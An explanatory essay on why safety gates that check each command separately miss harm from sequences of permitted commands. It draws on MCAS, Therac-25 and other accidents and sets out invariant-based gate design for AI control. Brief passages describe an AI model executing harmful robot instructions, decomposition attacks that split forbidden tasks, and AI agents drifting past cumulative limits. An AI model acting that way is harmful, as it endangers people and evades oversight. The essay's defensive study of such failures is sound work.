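# Harm from sequences of individually permitted commands

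## How can a device check every command and still let harm through?

Many machines check each command before carrying it out. An infusion pump compares the requested dose with a maximum, an industrial robot compares the requested speed with a limit, and a water heater compares the requested running time with the longest its maker allows. Even when every check works correctly, the machine can still do damage, because the effects of a command often outlast it. Water stays hot after the heater turns off, a drug stays in the blood for hours, and wear on a bearing is permanent. These effects can add up, so a series of commands, each within its limit, can harm a machine or a patient even when no single command in the series would have.

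A command gate checks each command that a controller sends to a device and lets through only those that pass. The controller may be a person at a panel, an ordinary program or an AI system. Simple gates are common in engineering, and some AI safety researchers want one in front of every dangerous machine.

### Provable contracts and guaranteed-safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a demanding version of the idea. Its "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification, meaning a rule precise enough for a machine to test, and lets the device act only if the action complies. The hardware is meant for drones, robots, DNA synthesizers and the processors that run AI. The paper's simplest examples are a lock that opens only for the correct key and a plane that will not fly into buildings. Part of the design comes from proof-carrying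 code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula in the 1990s. In proof-carrying code, a program arrives with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. A machine-checkable proof of this kind, sent with a command or a plan, is called a certificate.

The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their permitted length, so the search can be very hard, but a checker can be short and fast. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the Metamath library that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input. A powerful but untrusted system can therefore search for the proof, and the gate only has to check it.

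*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) places such checks in a wider framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, at best a formal proof, that the system meets the specification according to the model. The AI system has no direct contact with the world, since the verifier must approve each output first. A gate is attractive here because nobody has to trust the AI that sends the command. The guarantee does not depend on how developers built the system or on whether anyone can interpret its inner workings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas.

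Robot experiments suggest that it is worth keeping the check independent of the model. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) cites a hardware test called RoboHarm, in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot. Of 100 harmful instructions, the model refused 2 and carried out 60, including 17 of 20 instructions to stab a baby doll. Frontier models refuse such requests in conversation, but the control loop had no step that prompted the model to decide whether to refuse. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) adds that no sandbox can contain a physical action and many physical actions cannot be undone, so the check has to come before the action, in a place where the model can neither skip it nor argue with it.

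ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI agent within agreed guardrails. By November 2025 its leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. If devices that check commands spread without such a consensus, many parties will write the rules for many different devices, and some will probably choose the easiest rule to write, which is a limit on each command.

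### One command at a time

A per-command check evaluates each command without considering the ones before it. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, such a check would sit in a module that examines every action, or short chunk of actions, just before sending it to the robot. The module may reject the command, replace it with a safe halt or trim it to fit a limit. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) proposes a similar "action gate" that constrains low-level commands before they reach the motors, regardless of how the plan was produced. Neither design rules out a memory of earlier commands, but Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, a survey of open problems with AI agents, describe the runtime guards now in use as "stateless, per-action policies".

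A heater shows what such a policy leaves out. A 1 kW heating element sits in 1 kg of water at 20 °C, in a vessel that loses no heat. The water must not go above 60 °C. The gate accepts only the command "on for 10 seconds".

Each pulse delivers 1 kW × 10 s = 10 kJ. Warming 1 kg of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kJ, so a pulse raises the temperature by 10 / 4.19, or about 2.4 °C. Against a margin of 40 °C that is harmless, and the designer could prove it: starting from 20 °C, one pulse cannot bring the water anywhere near the limit. After *n* pulses, however, the temperature is

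T = 20 + 2.39 × n (in °C).

Sixteen pulses bring the water to 58.2 °C, and the seventeenth raises it to 60.6 °C, which is over the limit. If the pulses run back to back, this takes less than three minutes. The seventeenth pulse is the same command as the first and passes the same check. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the gate will keep allowing pulses until the water boils during the thirty-fourth.

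A stricter per-command limit only delays this. If the gate allows pulses of one second instead of ten, each adds about 0.24 °C, and the 168th takes the water past 60 °C after almost exactly the same total heating time. A per-command rule can keep this water below 60 °C permanently only if it never lets the heater run.

### What the check would have to take into account

The trace is the sequence of commands that a device has received, with their times. In this example, it is seventeen pulses and the times they arrived. The accumulated quantity is what successive commands add to. Here it is heat, but in other devices it may be dose, material, displacement or wear. The state is the set of physical facts at a given moment that, together with future commands, determine what happens next. For this heater, the water temperature is enough to describe the state because the mass, power and insulation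 never change.

Different traces can lead to the same state. With perfect insulation, sixteen pulses leave the water in the same state whether they come within three minutes or are spread over a day. The same trace since switch-on can also lead to different states, because the water may start at different temperatures. One pulse is harmless in water at 20 °C but breaks the limit in water at 59 °C.

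A history-dependent limit may allow or block the same command, depending on what came before it. For example, "Allow a pulse only if the water will stay at or below 60 °C afterwards" passes sixteen pulses and blocks the seventeenth. The gate can apply this limit with a thermometer or, given the starting temperature, with a counter. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples works the same way. Their processor needs a steady supply of digital tokens and performs the next computation only if the supply has not run out.

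Their definition of a provable contract leaves open whether the specification covers one action or a sequence of them. Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed-safe framework is stricter, requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification and to overestimate them where feasible. The per-command heater gate fails this requirement because it ignores the heat each pulse leaves behind for the next. The heater is therefore a counterexample to one shortcut for building guaranteed-safe AI, not to guaranteed-safe AI itself. The shortcut is to prove each command safe as if no others had come before it, then assume that the whole sequence is safe.

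Even a gate that meets the requirement gives a weaker guarantee over a longer run. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof relative to that model supports a real-world guarantee of (1 − ε)^n over *n* steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps.

Newer proof-checking gates do take past actions into account in some form. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, describe a gate called the Airlock, which runs an AI agent's request only if it comes with a proof that the agreed conditions will still hold. In their example, an agent booking travel may commit at most 2,000 euros in total. It books a hotel for 900 euros, and a second booking at that price would bring the total to 1,800. A third would bring it to 2,700, so no valid proof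 exists and the Airlock would block it. A gate that only capped each payment at 1,000 euros would allow all three. Ciliberto and colleagues also explain why rules about single actions often fall short. It is easy to say that a car must not crash, but much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering leads to a crash, and anyone writing permission rules for the pedals and the wheel needs that list in advance.

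A record of the past helps only if it contains the relevant facts. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a solver tests whether the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules are logically consistent. For the heater, this test would stop the seventeenth pulse if the description of the state included the water temperature. Without the temperature, the solver would receive the same formula seventeen times and return the same answer each time. The robot gates in *LEASH* (2026) receive camera images, the robot's state and the last five executed actions. Five pulses account for about 12 °C of the heater's 40 °C margin, and the list of the last five actions is the same before the sixth pulse as before the seventeenth. A gate with those inputs could not distinguish the two moments unless a thermometer was in the camera's view.

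*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on software agents, makes the same distinction between local violations and cumulative ones, which a monitor can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier events. Its monitor can return "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is incomplete, "unknown". A heater gate with a counter and no thermometer would need the "unknown" verdict after every power cut, because its record would be incomplete.

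### Four ways in which permitted commands add up to harm

Heat in a sealed vessel is the simplest case, since nothing leaves and order makes no difference. Permitted commands can add up to harm in four ways:

- The total is too large, as with the seventeen pulses.
- The commands come faster than their effect fades, as when an operator restarts an electric motor again and again before its windings have cooled.
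- The order or timing of the commands does the damage, as when small, equal pushes arrive in step with the natural swing of a structure.
- The commands go through several gates, none of which receives the whole sequence, as when two heaters warm the same water and each gate counts only its own pulses.

The categories overlap in practice. A real kettle loses heat, so seventeen pulses in a row will still bring it near 60 °C, but seventeen spread over a day may never do so. The effect of the total then depends on how quickly the pulses come.

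Even a well-designed history-dependent limit can fail when commands are divided among several devices. Suppose two heaters stand in the same kilogram of water, and each heater's gate correctly blocks its own seventeenth pulse. Together the gates pass 32 pulses, and the water reaches 96 °C. Lotfi and colleagues find the same gap among AI agents, where enforcement covers one agent at a time but some violations arise only from the combined actions of several.

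The sender of the commands may be an attacker, a faulty program or a well-meaning operator. An attacker may look for a harmful sequence, as in a decomposition attack on a language model, which splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. A faulty program may repeat a command, as flight-control software repeated nose-down commands in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Lotfi and colleagues give two examples with no attacker. In one, an AI agent that schedules traffic on a 5G network moves capacity away from the emergency services a little at a time. Each change passes its local check, but together they make the network miss its mandated recovery window. In another, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges, each justified on its own, that together break a rule on total observation time.

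The seventeenth pulse heats the water equally whether a saboteur, a software bug or a cook in a hurry sent it, and a limit that blocks it will block it for all of them. The Airlock likewise checks only whether a request preserves the agreed conditions, not what the agent's motives are. The sender does affect how likely harm is. A careless operator may never stumble on the one damaging sequence among thousands, while an attacker can search for it, so safe operation under ordinary use is weak evidence that a gate will stop someone who is trying to get past it.

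## Has harm of this kind happened?

Yes. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeated a command of limited size. Three older cases fit the pattern less closely: a radiotherapy overdose, an airliner that lost its tail fin, and a test that wrecked a generator.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in hard turns, they make the control column feel lighter than American rules allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control computer. When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the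 column feel heavier. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, setting it so that the plane holds its attitude without force on the column. They raise or lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the stabilizer's rear edge.

Each MCAS command could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, according to a summary of the redesign by the FAA (2020), America's aviation regulator. At that speed the largest command takes a little over nine seconds. The limit was lower at high airspeed, where a small movement of the stabilizer has a large effect. But the limit applied only to the size of each movement. MCAS moved the stabilizer by the same amount whatever its starting position, much as the heater gate allows a ten-second pulse whatever the water's temperature.

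After one command, MCAS paused. If the pilot then pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, even briefly, releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS gave another command if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. In a real high-angle manoeuvre, the reading would soon fall and the cycle would end. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle could continue for as long as the pilots kept trimming.

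The accumulated quantity was the stabilizer's displacement, and the pilots' own trimming removed some of it, as heat loss does in a kettle. Suppose that every command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down and that the pilots take back *p* degrees each time. Just after the *k*-th command, the displacement is

D = 2.5 + (k − 1) × (2.5 − p) (in degrees).

If the pilots undo each command completely, *p* is 2.5 and the displacement never exceeds 2.5 degrees. If they undo 2 degrees each time, the displacement reaches 5 degrees at the sixth command. If they only tap the switch, it reaches 5 degrees at the second command.

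Nothing in the software limited the total stabilizer movement from repeated MCAS commands. Boeing's safety analysis of the trim system, released under freedom-of-information law as *stablizer trim system* (2022), lists a rule that requires mechanical stops at the ends of the stabilizer's travel, but those stops allow far more movement than one MCAS command produces. The 737 also had a switch that cut off automatic trim when the pilot moved the column against it. MCAS bypassed this switch when the pilot pulled back, because pilots would be pulling back when MCAS was needed.

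#### The two flights

Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, described both flights to the Senate using data from their recorders. *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (Sumwalt, 2019) reports that the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. When the crew retracted the flaps after take-off, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back, and about five seconds later the stabilizer moved nose-down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, the automatic command came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but not fully in the last few cycles. The plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189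 people on board.

Far fewer commands were enough to bring down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain undid only part of the first nine-second stabilizer movement. He fully countered the second, but the rest of the first remained. The crew then appear to have used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. This stopped further commands but did not return the stabilizer to its earlier position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer once more, and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

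The cutout switches had worked on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault. That crew countered several commands, switched off the motor and flew on to their destination using the manual trim wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn as the plane speeds up and the stabilizer moves further out of position, so switching off the motor is more effective early in the sequence than late.

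#### How Boeing assessed repeated commands

Boeing considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and rated this hazard "major" for normal flight, two grades below "catastrophic". Sumwalt describes how test pilots in a simulator experienced a stabilizer movement with the speed and duration of an MCAS command. The tests did not simulate a failed sensor, so the pilots did not face the other warnings that such a failure produces. On both accident flights, the crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

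The assessment also covered repeated commands. The FAA had asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how the plane had been certified. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records Boeing's conclusion that several erroneous activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the plane to trim after each. In the formula above, this amounts to assuming that *p* is always 2.5. If that were true, each command would start from the same state, and a test of one would cover them all. But being in trim was not an invariant, a condition that every permitted command preserves, because each MCAS command disturbed it and only the pilots could restore it.

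The assumption had a basis in FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to expect pilots to quickly trim away unwanted forces. Manufacturers also assumed a pilot would take four seconds to notice a malfunction and respond, in which time MCAS would move the stabilizer only about one degree. JATR found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times and cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. On the Lion Air flight, the first MCAS movement ran for its full ten seconds before the crew trimmed against it.

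A page from a Boeing submission to Congress, as copied on a pilots' forum, shows similar reasoning about size. It describes an unintended activation as still subject to the 2.5-degree limit on "incremental stabilizer movement", which limits the size of each increment but not the number. In *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019), an aviation blogger objected that repeated activation gave a malfunctioning MCAS unlimited authority, so the malfunction should have been rated more serious.

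The increment had grown during development. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the original safety analysis gave MCAS a maximum of 0.6 degrees, against 2.5 degrees in the version that entered service. Four uncorrected commands at the old limit would have moved the stabilizer less than one command at the new limit. Boeing raised the limit when it extended MCAS from high speeds to low ones. JATR found that the formal safety assessment covered only the earlier, high-speed version, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case. It found no documented risk analysis of later versions. In Sumwalt's somewhat different account, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after Boeing decided on the change in March 2016, and left the rating as it was. The two accounts are compatible if Boeing ran those sessions without updating the formal assessment. Either way, the design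 still relied on the crew to undo repeated commands.

JATR saw a related weakness in the certification rules for modified aircraft. The process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. Boeing submitted its evidence change by change, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The NTSB warned in September 2019 that the same process was still in use for other aircraft.

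#### The repairs

The FAA's first fix, nine days after the Lion Air crash, was to order airlines to give pilots revised instructions for a runaway stabilizer. The agency had concluded from the plane's previous flight that an average crew could work out the problem. The software stayed the same, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS may now act only once in each high angle-of-attack event. If the pilots interrupt it with the trim switch, it may afterwards complete only the rest of the original command. For example, if it has used 1.5 of its 2.5 degrees, it has one degree left. It cannot begin a new command until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. This limit is history-dependent because the software must keep a record of whether MCAS has already acted in the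 current event, and by how much.

The new software also requires the angle of attack to rise from low to high after the plane has entered the conditions in which MCAS operates, so a high reading alone is no longer enough to trigger it. On both accident flights the faulty sensor was already reading high before the crew retracted the flaps, so this rule would probably have blocked even the first command. Applying the rule requires a record of earlier readings, because a reading that has just risen can be identical to one that has been stuck high since take-off.

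Another limit protects the pilots' ability to control the plane. When MCAS first acts, the software stores the stabilizer's position and then compares the current position with it. If the difference grows too large, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, early enough for the pilots to hold the plane level with the column alone. The limit uses both state (the current position) and history (the stored position). The stored position resets after one minute on autopilot, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to take effect, because the single-activation rule should stop MCAS first.

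The comparison of the two sensors depends mostly on state. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The differences on the accident flights, 20 and 59 degrees, were far above that threshold. The check needs some memory to time the disagreement and keep MCAS off afterwards, but not a record of stabilizer commands.

Comparing the sensors would have been enough for the fault that occurred on these flights. The limits on repetition matter when the computer can't compare them. If it detects an electrical failure in one sensor, it continues with only the other. If that sensor then gives a false reading, MCAS could still act wrongly, but only with a single command of at most 2.5 degrees.

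A separate monitor covers faults in the computers themselves. Each of the two flight-control computers now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation. A counter goes up while the two disagree and down while they agree, and when it reaches one second, the checking computer takes over. Several brief disagreements can therefore trigger the takeover, even if none lasts a full second.

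In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel found the redesign compliant and safe for a return to service. The panel judged the changes together, so its finding does not show how much each one contributed.

Accumulation was only part of what went wrong. Two of the seven safety issues on the FAA's list, the repeated commands and the fixed increments, concern accumulation directly. The others include reliance on one sensor, a warning of sensor disagreement that worked only on planes with an optional display, and maintenance. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilots' manual before the plane entered service. A correct sensor reading would have prevented the first command, but even with a wrong reading, a limit on the commands' total effect could have kept the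 plane controllable.

### Therac-25 at Hamilton, 1985

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine went into a "treatment pause" for faults that the software treated as minor. The operator could then press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. After five pauses, the machine suspended the treatment and required a full restart.

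In July 1985, at a cancer clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused about five seconds after the operator started a treatment. The display showed that the patient had received no dose. Such pauses were common, so the operator pressed P to continue, as staff usually did. The machine paused again, still showing no dose. The operator pressed P four times in all, and the fifth pause ended the treatment.

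The patient felt a burning sensation. An AECL technician later estimated that she had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in an ordinary treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement if she had lived.

This machine did keep a history. It counted pauses and would not continue after the fifth, but the risk to the patient came from the dose, which the software had recorded as zero. A gate with a complete record of the operator's commands would have had the same problem, because the recorded doses for the five attempts would still have totaled zero.

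The case is an imperfect example of harm by accumulation. If the estimated dose was spread evenly over the five attempts, each delivered roughly 2,600 to 3,400 rads, more than ten times an ordinary treatment. The first attempt would already have been a serious overdose, and the repetitions made it several times worse. A correct dose reading would have given the operator a reason to stop after the first attempt.

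AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch that reported the position of the turntable holding the beam equipment, and changed that part of the design. Overdoses followed at other clinics, and investigators traced some of them to software errors. AECL's eventual plan included independent hardware to shut off the beam. The plan also removed the easy repetition by suspending treatment after any interruption involving the dose-measuring system and requiring the operator to enter all the settings again.

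### American Airlines Flight 587, 2001

Rudder pedals swing an aircraft's nose left or right. As airspeed rose, a limiter on the Airbus A300-600 reduced how far the rudder could move. Within that limit, the pilot could push a pedal all the way down. The limit depended only on airspeed, not on earlier pedal inputs.

On 12 November 2001, shortly after take-off from New York, Flight 587 met turbulence from the wake of a larger aircraft. The first officer responded with full rudder one way, then the other, several times within about seven seconds. Each reversal came while the plane was still swinging from the one before, so the air was already pushing sideways on the tail fin when the rudder added its own force. The order and timing of the rudder movements caused the damage, much as pushes in step with a structure's swing make it swing further (resonance). The fin broke off and the plane crashed,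 killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

The NTSB's 2004 accident report (AAR-04/04) found that the fin had been stronger than the rules required. Certification requires a structure to survive one and a half times the "limit load", the largest load that designers expect in service, and the load on the fin was about twice the limit load. The rules for the rudder covered a full pedal input followed by a return to neutral, but not a full input in the opposite direction while the plane was still swinging. Many pilots also believed that no control input could break the aircraft below a certain airspeed, which was a reasonable reading of the rules for a single input but was wrong for a series of inputs.

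The NTSB called the first officer's inputs unnecessary and excessive. The contributing factors it named were parts of the airline's training programme and the design of the A300-600's rudder system, whose pedals were unusually sensitive at high speed.

In 2022 the FAA adopted a rule on rudder reversals for new designs of large aircraft. The structure must survive a full pedal input, a full reversal at the peak of the resulting swing, and a return to neutral. The pilot can still command this sequence, and no system has to track earlier inputs to guard against it, because the aircraft is strong enough to withstand it. But the rule covers only a single reversal, and the first officer of Flight 587 made several.

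### The Aurora generator test, 2007

Nobody in the first three cases was trying to cause harm, but in March 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory set out to destroy a large diesel generator in the Aurora test for the US Department of Homeland Security. The generator was connected to a power grid through a circuit breaker, a switch that operators routinely open and close.

A generator has to turn in step with the grid when the breaker closes. If it is out of step, the grid pulls it abruptly into line, which violently strains the shaft. The researchers caused this strain repeatedly by choosing when to open and close the breaker. The commands were ordinary, but their timing made them destructive. The generator shook, gave off smoke and was damaged beyond use, though no one was hurt.

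The fix was to add protective equipment that keeps a generator from reconnecting out of step with the grid. In 2010 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, issued an alert asking utilities to address the weakness. A gate that measures the generator and the grid at the moment of closing can block a dangerous command without any record of earlier ones. Counting breaker operations is not enough, because the count does not show whether the generator is in step.

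Aurora showed that an attacker could do physical damage with ordinary commands. The researchers had prepared access to the equipment, so the test is weak evidence of how likely such an attack is. These four cases also don't give a rate for accidental harm, since they are well known because something broke or someone was hurt. The Lion Air plane's previous flight had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated commands, and it landed safely. If the next crew had also landed safely, few people outside the airline would have heard of either flight.

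## When is checking one command at a time enough, and what must the gate remember when it is not?

Checking one command at a time is enough when no sequence of permitted commands can do harm, for example because each command's effect fades before later ones can add to it. Otherwise the gate must either read the device's state or remember enough to work without that reading, and the 737 MAX redesign added both abilities.

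### Three kinds of gate

Let *u* be a command, *x* the state of the device when the command arrives, and *m* the contents of the gate's memory. A gate is then a function *g* that returns "permit" or "refuse":

- g(u) depends on the command alone. The heater gate that accepted every ten-second pulse was of this kind.
- g(x, u) depends on the command and the current state. A heater gate with a thermometer is an example.
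- g(m, u) depends on the command and a memory, which the gate updates after each command by a fixed rule, m′ = d(m, u). A heater gate that counts pulses adds one to *m* whenever it lets a pulse through.

A gate of the form g(u) always returns the same result for the same command, so it cannot apply a limit that depends on history. Many real gates combine the other two forms, as the MCAS software does when it compares the stabilizer's position with a stored one. If effects fade over time, a gate with a memory also needs a clock, and each tick must update *m*, as a command does.

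### One condition that covers every sequence

Nobody can test every sequence of commands that a device might receive. Fortunately a designer who can read the state does not have to. Let f(x, u) be the state that results when the device carries out *u* from state *x*, and let *S* be the safe set, meaning all the states that the designer accepts. For the heater, *S* is every water temperature up to 60 °C. The designer needs to prove one condition:

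If x is in S and g(x, u) permits u, then f(x, u) is in S.

Suppose the device starts in *S*. By the condition, the first permitted command leaves it in *S*. If the first *k* permitted commands leave it in *S*, the next one starts in *S* and so also ends in *S*. By induction, no sequence of permitted commands can take the device out of *S*, whatever its length or order, so being in *S* is an invariant.

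A suitable rule for the heater allows a pulse only if the temperature plus 2.4 °C is at most 60 °C. The gate then refuses the seventeenth pulse but permits another if the water later cools to 57.6 °C. A pulse adds 2.39 °C, which the rule rounds up for safety. If the rule used 2.3 °C instead, the gate would permit a pulse at 57.7 °C, which would heat the water to just above the limit.

The invariant condition has to hold from every state in *S*, but the proof for the original heater gate covered only a pulse that starts at 20 °C. Boeing similarly assessed each MCAS activation from a plane in trim.

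For a gate that checks certificates, it is enough that each certificate proves the command leads from the *present* state to a state in *S*, since the induction extends this to the whole sequence. Proof that a command is safe from some standard starting state shows little about a sequence. A certificate expires as soon as the state changes, so the gate has to compare the state named in each certificate with the state of the device. Otherwise, a sender could collect seventeen certificates while the water was at 20 °C and use them one after another.

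The proof also makes two assumptions. First, the device must start in *S*, so a gate fitted to a vessel of water already at 65 °C guarantees nothing. Second, the state must stay in *S* between commands. In a perfectly insulated vessel, the temperature stays constant while the heater is off, but many devices keep changing when they receive no commands. The designer can handle this by treating "no command" as a command that the gate always permits, and that must therefore satisfy the condition too.

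### When a limit on each command is enough

By the same condition, g(u) is good enough when every command it permits is safe in every state that permitted commands can produce, since the gate cannot take the state into account. In practice, the designer looks for the worst permitted sequence and checks that it stays in *S*.

Suppose the heater's vessel now loses heat to a room at 20 °C. Between one pulse and the next, the water keeps a fraction *r* of its excess over room temperature, and each pulse then adds 2.4 °C. After *n* pulses the excess is

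2.4 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), which is always less than 2.4 / (1 − r).

The margin is 40 °C, so the water can never pass 60 °C if 2.4 / (1 − *r*) is at most 40, which means *r* is at most 0.94. If the water loses at least 6 per cent of its excess heat in every cycle, the original gate is safe without a thermometer or a counter, however many pulses it permits.

The worst sequence for this gate is back-to-back pulses, because g(u) does not enforce a pause between them. To pass the test, the vessel would have to lose 6 per cent of its excess heat every ten seconds, and an ordinary kettle cools far more slowly. Most kettles would pass if the pulses came an hour apart, but the designer can count on that gap only if something enforces it. A gate that enforces it has to store the time of the last pulse, so it no longer has the form g(u).

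A limit on each command can also be enough when each command replaces the effect of the last. "Turn the valve to 30 degrees" leaves the valve at 30 degrees however often the controller sends it, whereas repeating "turn the valve 30 degrees further" keeps turning it. If every permitted command sets a position within the safe range, the valve stays in that range. But such commands may still have other effects that build up. The rudder pedals on Flight 587 also set a position within a limit, but the plane's swing grew from one input to the next.

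If effects add up and do not fade, a fixed limit on each command blocks many commands that would be harmless. Let *B* be the budget and *N* the largest number of commands that might arrive. In the worst case all *N* commands are as large as the gate allows, so the limit on each can be at most B / N. The heater's budget is 40 °C. If 1,000 commands might arrive, each may add only 0.04 °C, which takes the heater about a sixth of a second. An operator who has sent ten such commands has used 1 per cent of the budget but still cannot get a ten-second pulse. A gate with a counter would have permitted the first sixteen ten-second pulses in full. In the Airlock's travel example, a fixed limit that had to keep twenty bookings within 2,000 euros would allow 100 euros for each, so the agent could not book its 900-euro hotel.

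The gate cannot count to *N* either, since it has no memory. *N* has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the slowest speed at which the device can accept commands and its working life. Without such a bound, the only safe fixed limit is zero.

### A safe state must leave a way to stop

Refusing a pulse makes the heater safe because the water gets no hotter. With a moving machine, refusing a command may come too late.

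Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall, and each second a controller can command it to speed up or brake by one metre per second. At speed *v*, the cart needs v² / 2 metres to stop. When it is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the controller commands it to speed up. A second later it will be 6.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second. A gate that only tests whether the next position is clear of the wall will permit this command. But the cart will then need 8 metres to stop, so even if it brakes all the way, it will hit the wall at about 1.7 metres per second.

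The designer therefore has to leave out of *S* every state from which a collision has become unavoidable. If *d* is the distance to the wall, the states that remain are those in which

h = d − v² / 2

is zero or more. Full braking leaves *h* unchanged, because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the cart travels. From any state in this smaller set the cart can therefore always stop in time. The gate should refuse the request to speed up, since it would reduce *h* from 5.5 to −1.5.

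Control engineers call a function like *h* a control barrier function. It is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. For a device that takes commands in discrete steps, the gate permits *u* only if

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x),

where γ is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designer chooses. Every state in the safe set must also have at least one command that meets this test. Without that second requirement, the gate could reach a state in which it has to refuse everything, and the device would still be moving.

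If γ is 1, the test only requires *h* to stay at zero or above, which is the invariant condition again. A smaller γ limits how much of the remaining margin one command may use. For the heater, *h* is 60 minus the temperature. With γ = 0.1, a pulse may use at most a tenth of the remaining margin, so the gate permits seven pulses and refuses the eighth at about 36.7 °C, when a tenth of the margin is 2.33 °C and a pulse would add 2.39 °C. This seems stricter than necessary for a kettle, but it is more useful for a machine that can be jolted or whose sensors are slightly off, because the machine approaches its limit in smaller and smaller steps.

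The cart also shows that choosing what to do after refusing a command needs as much care as deciding to refuse it. At 10 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, the cart can stop with 2 metres to spare. If the gate drops the next command and lets the cart coast, one second later it will be 6 metres away and need 8 to stop, so the gate has to brake when it refuses. Many barrier-function gates replace a refused command with the closest one that passes. A heater gate that did this (with γ = 1) would replace the seventeenth request with a pulse of about seven and a half seconds, enough to bring the water to 60 °C.

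### A stand-in for the missing sensor

Many accumulated quantities are harder to measure than temperature. No simple gauge shows how much fatigue has built up in a metal part or how much of a drug remains in a patient's tissue. In such cases, the gate has to calculate a proxy for the state from the commands it has allowed.

For the insulated heater, the stand-in is 20 + 2.39 × *m*, where *m* is the number of pulses so far. The invariant proof still works if the real state is never worse than the stand-in, so the designer often has to assume the worst. If the water might be as warm as 30 °C at switch-on, the gate has to start counting from 30 °C and can permit only twelve pulses. If the vessel loses heat at an unknown rate, the designer has to assume that it loses none, and the gate will refuse every pulse after the last permitted one, even when the water has gone cold. To permit more, the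 gate needs a clock and the vessel's minimum cooling rate, and the guarantee can fail if that rate is wrong.

The simplest thing a gate can remember is the last reported value. Puys, Roch and Potet (2016) say that filters protecting industrial control systems from malicious messages usually judge each message on its own. In *Domain Specific Stateful Filtering with Worst-Case Bandwidth*, they design a filter that stores such values. Their example is a disconnector, a switch that must not move while current flows through it, because an electric arc would form and could injure people nearby. The disconnector connects one power line to two others, and a circuit breaker protects each line. A command to move the disconnector can be safe or dangerous depending on which breakers are open, so the filter stores the last known position of each of the three breakers as one bit. It lets the command through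 only if the breaker on the first line is open or the breakers on both other lines are.

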